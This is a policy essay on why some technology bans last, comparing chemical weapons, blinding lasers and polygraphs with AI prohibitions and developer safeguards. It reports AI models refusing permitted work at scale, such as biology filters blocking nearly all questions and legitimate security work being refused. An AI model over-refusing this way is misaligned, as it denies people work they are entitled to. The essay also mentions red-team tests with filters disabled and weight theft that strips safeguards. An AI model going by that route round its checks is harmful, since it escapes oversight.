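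The OPCW also lists documented uses in Iraq, Malaysia and Britain. Islamic State, an armed group that cannot join the treaty, fired mustard gas in Iraq. In 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. The United States blames North Korea, which never joined the treaty. In 2018, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury and later killed a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. Britain blames Russia, which denies it. Syria and Russia are therefore the only treaty members among the likely culprits.

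None of this approaches the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, when Iraq fired 54,000 chemical artillery shells. Iraq was also breaking a treaty, the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their manufacture or storage, as The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* points out, so an army could lawfully keep them until it decided that using them was worth the criticism. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans production and stockpiling, which lets inspectors find violations years before an attack. Some of the improvement probably has other causes, since few wars since 1997 have resembled the Iran–Iraq war.

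### Gas for the police

In October 2002 Chechen gunmen took about 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in an anaesthetic gas before storming the building, and the gas killed more than 120 hostages. British scientists later found traces of two relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, on survivors' clothes and in a survivor's urine.

Russia could argue that this was lawful. One of the treaty's permitted purposes is "law enforcement including domestic riot control", and the word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than tear gas. Some American states execute prisoners with injected drugs, and few governments call those drugs chemical weapons.

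One argument against letting police use knockout gas is that nobody can control how much each person in a crowded theatre inhales, and the dose that puts one person to sleep will kill another. A second concern is that armies could use it too. If police can stockpile the gas, a government has a legal reason to develop it, produce it in bulk and design devices that spread it, and soldiers often do work that their government describes as law enforcement.

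The OPCW's scientific advisers concluded that drugs acting on the central nervous system don't fit the Chemical Weapons Convention's definition of riot control agents, whose effects must wear off soon after exposure. In December 2021 the members voted, with Russia against, that spraying such drugs as aerosols for law enforcement is not consistent with the treaty. The decision doesn't mention darts or injections, and it relies on members to follow an interpretation that some of them rejected.

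The dispute over tear gas is more about facts than interpretation. Police may use a tear gas grenade on a crowd, but armies may not use the same grenade as a method of warfare. On three visits to Ukraine, OPCW teams confirmed that samples from the front line contained CS, a common tear gas. Their job did not include determining who had used it.

Members must declare which riot control agents they hold, but the OPCW has no power to inspect the stocks routinely and says it cannot verify that only police use them. This part of the treaty most resembles a ban on one use of an AI model, because possession is lawful and the quantity held is weak evidence of how the agents will be used. Allegations of misuse have also multiplied recently.

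### Lasers that blind

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. By the 1980s they could also build lasers meant to burn enemy soldiers' retinas. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross brought eye doctors, lawyers and military experts together to study the injuries. In 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes, including a rifle-mounted device that was close to production. The Pentagon changed its policy that September and cancelled the device in October, the same month a conference in Vienna adopted the ban.

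Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed", as their only combat function or one of several, to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. It defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200, meaning a person must be within 20 feet to read what a healthy eye can read from 200. Armies must take feasible precautions with their other lasers, but accidentally blinding someone with a range-finder does not breach the ban.

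About 110 countries have joined the ban on blinding laser weapons, including the United States, Russia and China. Many armies now carry "dazzlers", lasers that blind people briefly, and American troops in Iraq used them to stop drivers at checkpoints. Dazzlers lawfully give soldiers much of what they wanted from blinding lasers.

Most of the alleged breaches fall outside the protocol on blinding laser weapons. In 1995 a Chinese state company advertised that its ZM-87 laser could injure eyes more than two kilometres away, but China reportedly stopped making it around 2000. In 2003 North Korea, which has not joined the protocol, aimed a laser at two American helicopters without hurting the crews. The United States complained in 2018 that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two pilots, and the Philippines said in 2023 that a Chinese coastguard ship had temporarily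 blinded some of its sailors. China denied wrongdoing in both cases.

No army appears to have used a banned blinding laser in battle since 1998. But a laser that blinds for a minute at long range might blind permanently at short range, and whether it breaches the protocol depends on what it was designed to do. The protocol has no inspectors to check the designs. Like the Geneva Protocol, it also doesn't forbid building or storing the weapons, so there would be little warning before an army used them.

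### Lie detectors at work

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. By the mid-1980s, American employers were giving about 2 million tests a year, many of them to people applying for jobs in shops and banks. Congress banned most of this in the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. A private employer may not require or even suggest a test, use test results, or punish someone for refusing.

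The law does not apply to federal, state or local government, so an examiner can lawfully test an applicant to the CIA but not someone applying to be a shop assistant. Among private employers, security firms and drug companies can test some applicants. Any employer investigating a specific theft can ask an employee to take a test if it reasonably suspects the employee and the employee had access to the missing property. Even then, the employer has to give written notice and cannot dismiss the employee just for refusing.

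Forecasters at the time expected the law to stop about 85 percent of private tests, leaving perhaps 300,000 a year. Nobody seems to have counted them since. Routine testing of job applicants clearly collapsed, because companies had advertised and scheduled it openly, and it is now rare outside the exempt industries. It is unknown how many small employers still break the rule. However, workers always know when they are given a polygraph test. They can sue, and employers have to display a notice telling them so.

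Written "integrity tests" partly replaced polygraphs. They ask applicants whether they have ever stolen from an employer, or what they think of people who do. The Act covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and "similar" devices, so it doesn't apply to paper forms. Companies were already buying such tests before 1988, and publishers then marketed them as a replacement for the polygraph. Estimates from around 1990 put the number of applicants taking them at several million a year, roughly as many as had taken polygraph tests. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1990 that the research neither proved nor disproved that the tests could predict dishonesty.

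Integrity tests were only partly a relabelled lie detector. They serve the same purpose and can also reject honest applicants, but they don't involve strapping applicants to a machine while a stranger presses them to confess, which had drawn many complaints to Congress. Massachusetts went further than the federal ban by including written examinations used to detect deception. A job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS under the Massachusetts law for using software to analyse recorded video interviews, and a federal judge let the case proceed in 2024.

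Government agencies kept using the polygraph despite evidence that it was inaccurate. The National Academy of Sciences calculated in 2003 that if 10 of 10,000 employees were spies, a test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

### Five explanations

People who study such bans usually credit their survival to one or more of five things: the banned use was worth little, good substitutes existed, breaches left visible traces, there were few suppliers, or the relevant professionals supported the ban. These explanations must also fit the bans that failed, the oldest of which is the 1899 Hague declaration against shells whose sole purpose was to spread poison gas. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders dug into its trenches, and could argue that it had fired no shells. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Chemical Weapons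 in the Asia-Pacific*, both sides later used chemical weapons on an industrial scale.

| Ban | Value of the banned use | Substitutes | Traces of a breach | Suppliers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, 1997 (holds, with serious breaches) | Low against troops with masks, higher against civilians | Conventional weapons | Residues, injuries and factories | Thousands of chemical plants | Industry helped to design inspections |
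| Blinding lasers, 1998 (holds) | Low | Dazzlers and ordinary weapons | Eye injuries, but design is hard to prove | Few | Eye doctors supported it |
| Lie detectors at work, 1988 (holds) | Doubtful | Integrity tests, references | The worker always knows | A few thousand examiners | Psychologists mostly supported it, examiners opposed it |
| Poison gas shells, 1899 (collapsed) | High in a stalemate | Poor | Obvious | Few | Leading chemists worked on gas |
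| Commercial whaling, 1986 (holds, but Japan relabelled its hunt and left) | Modest | Other meat | Ships and carcasses | Few fleets | Scientists divided |
| Police face matching in New Orleans, 2020 (repealed) | High in police opinion, low in the search records | Ordinary detective work | Few | Few | Police leaders opposed it |

The number of suppliers explains very little about which bans lasted. Few companies sold face matching software and only a handful of countries hunted whales, but thousands of plants could make ingredients for chemical weapons. Having few suppliers makes a ban easier to enforce if someone wants to.

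Visible traces of violations matter more for compliance with a ban than for its survival. Everyone could see the gas at Ypres, but that did not save the ban, because each army wanted the weapon and could retaliate in kind. Traces help when someone has a reason to complain and somewhere to take the complaint. A worker given an illegal polygraph test can sue, but a marcher whom police identified from a photograph may never find out.

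Professionals can help a ban last or help end it. American chemical companies lobbied the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, partly because the treaty restricts trade with countries outside it. The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA also organised the meeting that ended the pause. Professionals who earn their living from the lawful uses tend to be the most dependable supporters of a ban, since a scandal about the banned use would damage their business.

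Low value is the explanation that fits best, since the banned use was worth little in all three lasting bans. An army with masks, artillery and aircraft gains little from gas, soldiers can use dazzlers instead of blinding lasers, and the polygraph was poor at finding thieves. The balloon ban fits too, because states obeyed it when balloons were useless and declined to renew it once they had airships. But low value is not enough unless the people who decide also believe the use is worth little. The New Orleans council lifted its ban on face matching because it believed the software would help while murders were rising, although later searches found few suspects. Whale meat was worth little to Japan's economy, but the government cared about the principle, the industry and the coastal towns.

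A substitute can help a ban or undermine its purpose. Dazzlers probably made the laser protocol easier to comply with, and they cause less lasting harm than the blinding lasers it bans. If integrity tests reject honest applicants as often as polygraphs did, the polygraph ban will have survived partly because employers gave up so little.

### The trouble with studying survivors

It is hard to tell why bans last by choosing three that did and looking for what they share. With five explanations and six cases, some pattern is bound to appear. The cases are also famous, and dozens of forgotten bans on low-value uses may have failed for reasons nobody recorded.

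The value of a banned use also depends partly on the ban itself. American and Soviet generals once thought gas useful enough to store tens of thousands of tonnes of it. But armies that stop training with gas stop finding uses for it, and after thirty years their officers will say that it was never much good. If the ban had collapsed in 1999, officers would have had a much higher opinion of gas.

A better study would follow every ban adopted in some period. It could start with the 127 AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted in July 2026, score each one now for value, substitutes, traces, suppliers and professional support, and check in ten years which had held. Until then, the claim that bans last when the banned use has little value rests on a consistent pattern in a few cases and on its plausibility.

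### Which conditions AI meets

The quantity test does not work for software. A company that needs ink has no use for 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol, but a company that uses a chatbot for a harmless task holds the same file as one that uses it for a forbidden task. Using a model does not use it up, and a second copy costs almost nothing. The AI Act's test of intended purpose depends on what the provider says its system is for, and there is no quantity to check that against.

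The nearest equivalent to the quantity of a chemical is the amount of use, such as the number of calls an employer scores in the name of safety. But only whoever runs the model has that count. Five grams of thiodiglycol are no threat to anybody, whereas a single request to a model can identify a demonstrator or produce a picture that humiliates a schoolgirl.

Whether the remaining conditions are met depends on the use. Sexual deepfakes of real people and child sexual abuse material come closest to meeting them. No respectable industry or ministry wants to defend these uses, the pictures are evidence, and the victim or somebody who knows them often finds out. App stores and payment firms have other business to protect, as the chemical companies did in 1997. These bans are weakest on supply, because anybody can download an open-weight image model.

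A ban on emotion recognition at work will probably remain law because the technology, like the polygraph, is of doubtful accuracy and employers have other ways to judge their staff. Compliance is less certain, because software can score a recorded voice without the speaker noticing, whereas people given a polygraph test know they are being tested. A duty to tell workers which systems analyse them, with a right to sue like the one in the US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, would help workers notice and challenge violations.

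Police and military uses meet almost none of the conditions for a lasting ban. Officers and commanders think these uses are valuable, the evidence stays in official systems, and the same agencies often write or interpret the rules. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on Pentagon use through a dispute with the department, but the department could replace it with another supplier. The closest arms-control precedent may be gas in 1915, when armies in a stalemate believed the banned weapon could win the war.

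## Would it work better to restrict the capability or to regulate the use case by case?

A ban on a use leaves the technology available to everyone and depends on someone noticing forbidden uses. Legislators who doubt that anyone will notice can instead restrict what the technology is able to do, or keep the use lawful and have an authority decide who may do it and when.

### The case for targeting uses

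Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators should normally target the uses of AI and their results rather than technical features of the model. Legislators wrote most of the past decade's AI rules for task-specific systems, such as software that scores loan applicants. Wang and colleagues identify four assumptions in those rules that do not hold for general-purpose models.

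The rules assumed that AI systems share a purpose. Software for hiring, lending and choosing tenants helps make decisions about people, so it all raises the same concerns about fairness and explanation, and one law can cover it. A general-purpose model can do this work too, but it can also write children's stories and computer code, which carry very different risks.

The rules also assumed that a developer could test a system properly before selling it. The maker of a loan model can set aside some old loans, see whether the model predicts which borrowers defaulted, and let an outside auditor repeat the test. Developers don't train a general-purpose model for one task, so there is no obvious result to check. Its score on multiple-choice questions is a poor guide to how well it will do a particular job after a customer adapts it.

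The legal questions used to be mostly about discrimination, privacy and due process. General-purpose models add copyright, defamation, fraud and weapons control, each with its own experts and precedents. The supply chain also used to be short. The developer of a hiring tool often built it with the employer and could foresee the harm it might do. The developer of a general model often can't, and courts rarely hold people liable for harm they could not foresee.

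The best argument for regulating uses is that they have no common purpose. A regulator who ignores what people do with a model can regulate little except its size or the computing power used to train it. A common threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Wang and colleagues point out that such a threshold can miss a small model that spreads misinformation and catch a large one that models the climate, and that it goes out of date as developers learn to train good models with less computing power. It also invites evasion, as the EU's rules on genetically modified crops did when seed companies turned to radiation to alter crops instead.

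The longer supply chain weakens the case for their recommendation. Regulators could enforce a rule about hiring software against the company that sold it, because the software had no other use. With a general-purpose model, the same rule applies mainly to the employer, and few outsiders can see how the employer uses the model. Wang and colleagues respond that regulators should look at the whole "risk chain", every step from a bad intention to the harm, and strengthen the existing obstacles along it. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, so governments can license the people who handle dangerous germs and require suppliers to screen orders.

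Restricting the capability works when the misuse requires something scarce. A call-centre manager who wants to score agents' moods already has the recordings, the software and power over the staff, and there is no supplier to screen. The recommendation is therefore still useful as advice on what to forbid, but it doesn't make the bans on emotion recognition or social scoring easier to enforce.

Wang and colleagues accept technical rules as a last resort, when rules about uses would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its drawbacks. One of their examples is a requirement that image generators block sexual deepfakes, which is close to what the EU has since enacted. Another is face recognition, which some scholars want to ban outright, and for this example Wang and colleagues cite the American local bans. But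 most of those bans bind only government departments, and San Francisco had to amend its ban within seven months so that staff could keep ordinary phones. The local bans are better evidence for the general recommendation to regulate uses than for the exception allowing technical rules.

Their criticism is also aimed mainly at indirect measures such as computing power. A law can describe the ability itself, such as naming a stranger from a photograph, and that description will not go out of date when training gets cheaper. The law would still need a reliable test for the ability, which raises the problem with evaluations again.

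### Weighing misuse against use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that nearly every measure that hinders bad uses also hinders good ones, which they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They generally prefer to act later, for example by filtering phishing emails or prosecuting the senders, because more facts are known by then. They think restricting a capability is warranted when later measures are not enough, the potential harm is high, and the restriction can mostly spare good uses.

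Their formula multiplies the value of what is at stake by how precisely the measure hits its target:

(misuses × harm of each) ÷ (uses × benefit of each) × (share of misuses caught ÷ share of good uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught good use)

A measure prevents more harm than the benefit it loses if the ratio of the two is above 1. Suppose people ask a model a million lawful biology questions a year, each worth $2 to them. Ten other people try to use it for something terrible, and the expected harm of each attempt is $500,000. A filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks a fifth of the lawful questions prevents $4.5 million of harm and loses $400,000 of benefit, a ratio of about 11.

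Now suppose that another developer offers a model without a filter.

| What blocked users do | Harm avoided | Benefit lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds another model | $4.5 million | $400,000 | 11.3 |
| Attackers find one 95 percent as useful to them, and lawful users give up | $225,000 | $400,000 | 0.6 |
| Attackers find one 95 percent as useful, and lawful users recover half their benefit | $225,000 | $200,000 | 1.1 |
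| Attackers and lawful users both find one 95 percent as useful | $225,000 | $20,000 | 11.3 |

Substitutes weaken the case for a restriction most when attackers switch to them and lawful users don't. This is the more likely pattern, because an attacker has a strong reason to look for a substitute, while a nurse who gets a refusal may give up or work for a hospital that allows only one product. If both groups switch equally easily, the ratio of misuse prevented to lawful use lost recovers, but the filter then prevents very little misuse and may not be worth the cost of building.

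The harm figure is close to a guess. An expected harm of $500,000 could represent a one in two million chance of a pandemic that costs a trillion dollars. If the true chance is one in 20 million, the filter avoids $450,000 of harm even if attackers have no substitute, which is barely more than the $400,000 it costs. Nobody has data that could tell these two probabilities apart. The filter's precision is easier to improve. If it wrongly blocked 3 percent of lawful questions instead of 20, the lost benefit would fall to $60,000, and the restriction would be worthwhile even at the lower probability. At the original probability, it would be worthwhile even if every attacker had the substitute and every blocked lawful user gave up.

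Anderljung and Hazell apply their reasoning to toxins, harmful images and phishing. In 2021 two researchers reversed the setting that makes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, penalise toxic molecules. In a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell would keep such programs on the developer's server, block results above some level of toxicity, and let researchers who work on antidotes apply for approval. The two researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so others could build their own. Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people who can generate toxins this way still helps, and that controls on the companies that synthesise chemicals probably matter more.

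"Protecting Society from AI Misuse" sees no significant trade-off in restricting an app such as DeepNude, which existed to remove women's clothes from photographs, because its good uses are worth so little. The paper is more doubtful about filtering phishing emails, because they look like ordinary ones. It mainly recommends that developers log suspicious requests and make generated text traceable, which barely affects honest users.

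### What developers restricted in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's limits on dangerous knowledge follow this logic fairly closely. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not yet established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the filters targeted only long, end-to-end assistance that was "additive to what is already possible without large language models". The company did not try to hide the chemical formula for sarin, which anybody can look up.

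The limits on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, were much blunter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing that most of the people affected would be innocent, so that it could offer the model for other work sooner. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that under 5 percent of sessions triggered any safeguard. Refusals were far more common in some fields. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI had nearly 100 percent of its biology and cybersecurity questions refused.

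Anthropic itself supplied a substitute by sending blocked questions to an older, weaker Claude model, which answered them if it could. The switch denies an attacker the newer model's added abilities but probably makes little difference to a patient asking about a blood test.

In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85 percent in its tests. Users had been mocking the old version, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one who joked that even the new one would not explain how babies are made. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but its announcement gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell how many more, if any, it misses than the old one did.

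Anthropic justified the remaining limits by saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious person abilities that "they could not find anywhere else". This is the substitute test, and its result depends on what other companies release. If a rival releases an equally capable model without filters, or one that people can download, the limits on Fable 5 will mostly inconvenience Anthropic's own customers.

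OpenAI has moved in a similar direction in cybersecurity, where the same skill helps both people who repair flaws and people who exploit them. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), some of its security partners had complained that earlier models refused legitimate work. OpenAI now verifies users and gives those it approves a less restricted model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* says that approved defenders can analyse malware, for example, but that the safeguards still block stealing passwords and attacking other people's systems.

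Strictly speaking, these limits do not prohibit a capability, because the ability stays in the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has the strong safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the testing group SecureBio, describes tests of OpenAI's newest model with different safeguards switched off. With the outer filters disabled, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, as the versions with full safeguards had done throughout.

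Filters leave a model's dangerous ability in place for anyone who can remove them. Anthropic's 2025 measures also limited how fast data could leave its servers, because a thief with the model's weights could run it without the filters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes suppressing a dangerous ability as an alternative to teaching a model to refuse. Suppression would protect against theft too, but it would also take the ability away from vetted scientists.

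Governments can also impose such limits. The United States put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their release because of cybersecurity concerns. It lifted them some weeks later, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*.

The filters also catch people whose intentions are unclear. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that Anthropic stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic listed this among attempts at research that could have supported biological weapons. But ordinary virologists write grant applications too, and a funding body would have read this one. Blocking it is easier to defend if a genuine virologist can apply for vetted access and get a decision within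 a reasonable time.

### Rules and standards

Vetting means judging each use instead of the capability as a whole, and legal theorists have long studied when that is a good idea. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. A rule's content is set before people act, as with a speed limit of 50, while a standard's is set afterwards, as when a court decides whether somebody drove too fast for the conditions. In the encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates this timing from precision, since a rule can be simple or extremely detailed.

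Rules usually take more work to write, and standards take more work to apply. Suppose a legislature could spend 2,000 hours drafting a precise ban that takes one hour to apply to each case, or 200 hours drafting a standard that takes ten hours per case. The ban takes less time overall if there are more than 200 cases. The standard is better if only a handful of cases arise, or if they differ so much that nobody could have foreseen them.

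Rules fit some cases badly. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer illustrated this with a restaurant's "no dogs" sign. The owner wants to prevent disturbance, but the sign excludes a sleeping guide dog and admits a screaming adult. Schauer thought that a rule has to apply in at least some of these cases, because a rule that gives way whenever it fits badly no longer constrains decisions.

A bright line is also hard to bargain away, because nobody can argue that their own case is special. But when a rule catches harmless cases, people push for exceptions and have a good argument for them. Harmless cases led San Francisco to narrow its face recognition ban, Anthropic to narrow Fable 5's biology filter, and OpenAI to delete its ban on military uses altogether. A legislature that writes the obvious exceptions into the law at the start leaves its opponents with weaker examples.

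Some bans are less clear-cut than they look. The EU's ban on manipulative AI requires a regulator to decide afterwards whether the harm was "significant", and its ban on sexual deepfakes depends on whether safeguards were "reasonable and adequate". In Kaplow's terms, both rely heavily on standards. They have the uncertainty of case-by-case judgement as well as a ban's fines and reputation for rigidity.

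### Warrants, licences and high-risk systems

Case-by-case regulation comes in several forms, which differ mainly in what the authority examines.

| Instrument | What somebody approves | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant | One search, before it happens | A judge | Takes time for every use, and the judge hears only the police |
| Licence | A person or organisation, for a range of uses | A regulator, or the developer in vetted access | Nobody looks at each use after approval |
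| High-risk category in the AI Act | A type of system, before it goes on sale | Usually the provider, which assesses itself | Outsiders mostly check afterwards, if at all |

Warrants suit uses that are rare and aimed at a particular person. They could not work for a chatbot that receives millions of requests a day. Even for police face searches, warrants require willing judges, which New Orleans did not have.

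A licence takes less work to administer because the authority decides once. The developers' vetting programmes are private licences. Unlike most public licensing authorities, the company writes the criteria itself, can change them overnight, and need not give a rejected applicant a hearing. A small university or a foreign hospital may find it harder to get approval than a large American drug company. Demand can also overwhelm a licensing scheme, as it did when the FAA granted thousands of nearly identical drone exemptions.

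The AI Act's high-risk category requires the least work from the authorities, so it can cover the most systems. Providers must manage risks, keep documents and design for human oversight, and deployers must keep logs. But under these rules, a rejected loan applicant can't be sure that anyone outside the bank examined the decision. The EU has also postponed the main duties.

A permit system has the same detection problem as a ban, because it has to catch people who don't apply. It can even make detection harder. If a city bans face searches entirely, an email asking for one is evidence of a breach, but if the police may run some searches, an unlawful one can go unnoticed among the lawful ones. Permits do give lawful users a reason to identify themselves and leave records. A developer that knows which laboratories it has approved can look harder at an anonymous account that asks the same questions,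 and an auditor can compare the search log with the list of warrants.

### Matching the option to the use

Restricting the capability makes most sense for detailed help with biological weapons and for child sexual abuse material, because the harm is extreme or certain and punishment comes too late to prevent it. Child sexual abuse material has almost no lawful use, so even a blunt restriction blocks little that is legitimate. Biology has many lawful uses, so a restriction there needs a precise filter and a licence for scientists. Several developers also need to adopt it, because people could otherwise switch to a substitute.

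Sexual deepfakes of adults fall in between. Generating naked bodies has lawful uses, but undressing a stranger from a photograph has almost none. The EU's requirement to install safeguards suits this case better than Minnesota's law, which, as xAI reads it, comes close to banning the capability altogether.

A plain ban on the use suits emotion recognition at work and social scoring by public bodies. Emotion recognition software has harmless uses elsewhere, so restricting the capability would take it away from people who want it, such as an autistic man who uses it to follow conversations. Licensing would require an official to weigh each employer's reasons, but the objection is to employers' power over staff, which is much the same in every call centre. The organisations that might break the ban have budgets, contracts and employees who might complain, so it is at least enforceable in principle.

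A warrant, or something close to it, suits police searches of photographs after a serious crime. These searches are few enough for a judge to examine, as the 13 in New Orleans were, and their benefit varies greatly from case to case. A ban with a short list of exceptions is more suitable for scanning everybody in a crowd, because a judge can't assess the case against thousands of people nobody suspects. Loan and job decisions are far too numerous for warrants and mostly legitimate, so the high-risk category is a reasonable choice once its duties apply. None of these three approaches suits phishing very well, because the law already punishes the fraud and email filters have access to more of the evidence than the model does.

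Weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision are the hardest to assign to either approach. If a supplier restricts the capability, an army can switch to another supplier, and case-by-case permits are too slow for combat. A legislated ban on the use avoids both problems, because it binds the army whichever model it buys and commanders know the limit before an operation starts. The ban would have to define what counts as a human decision, or a hurried approval would satisfy it.
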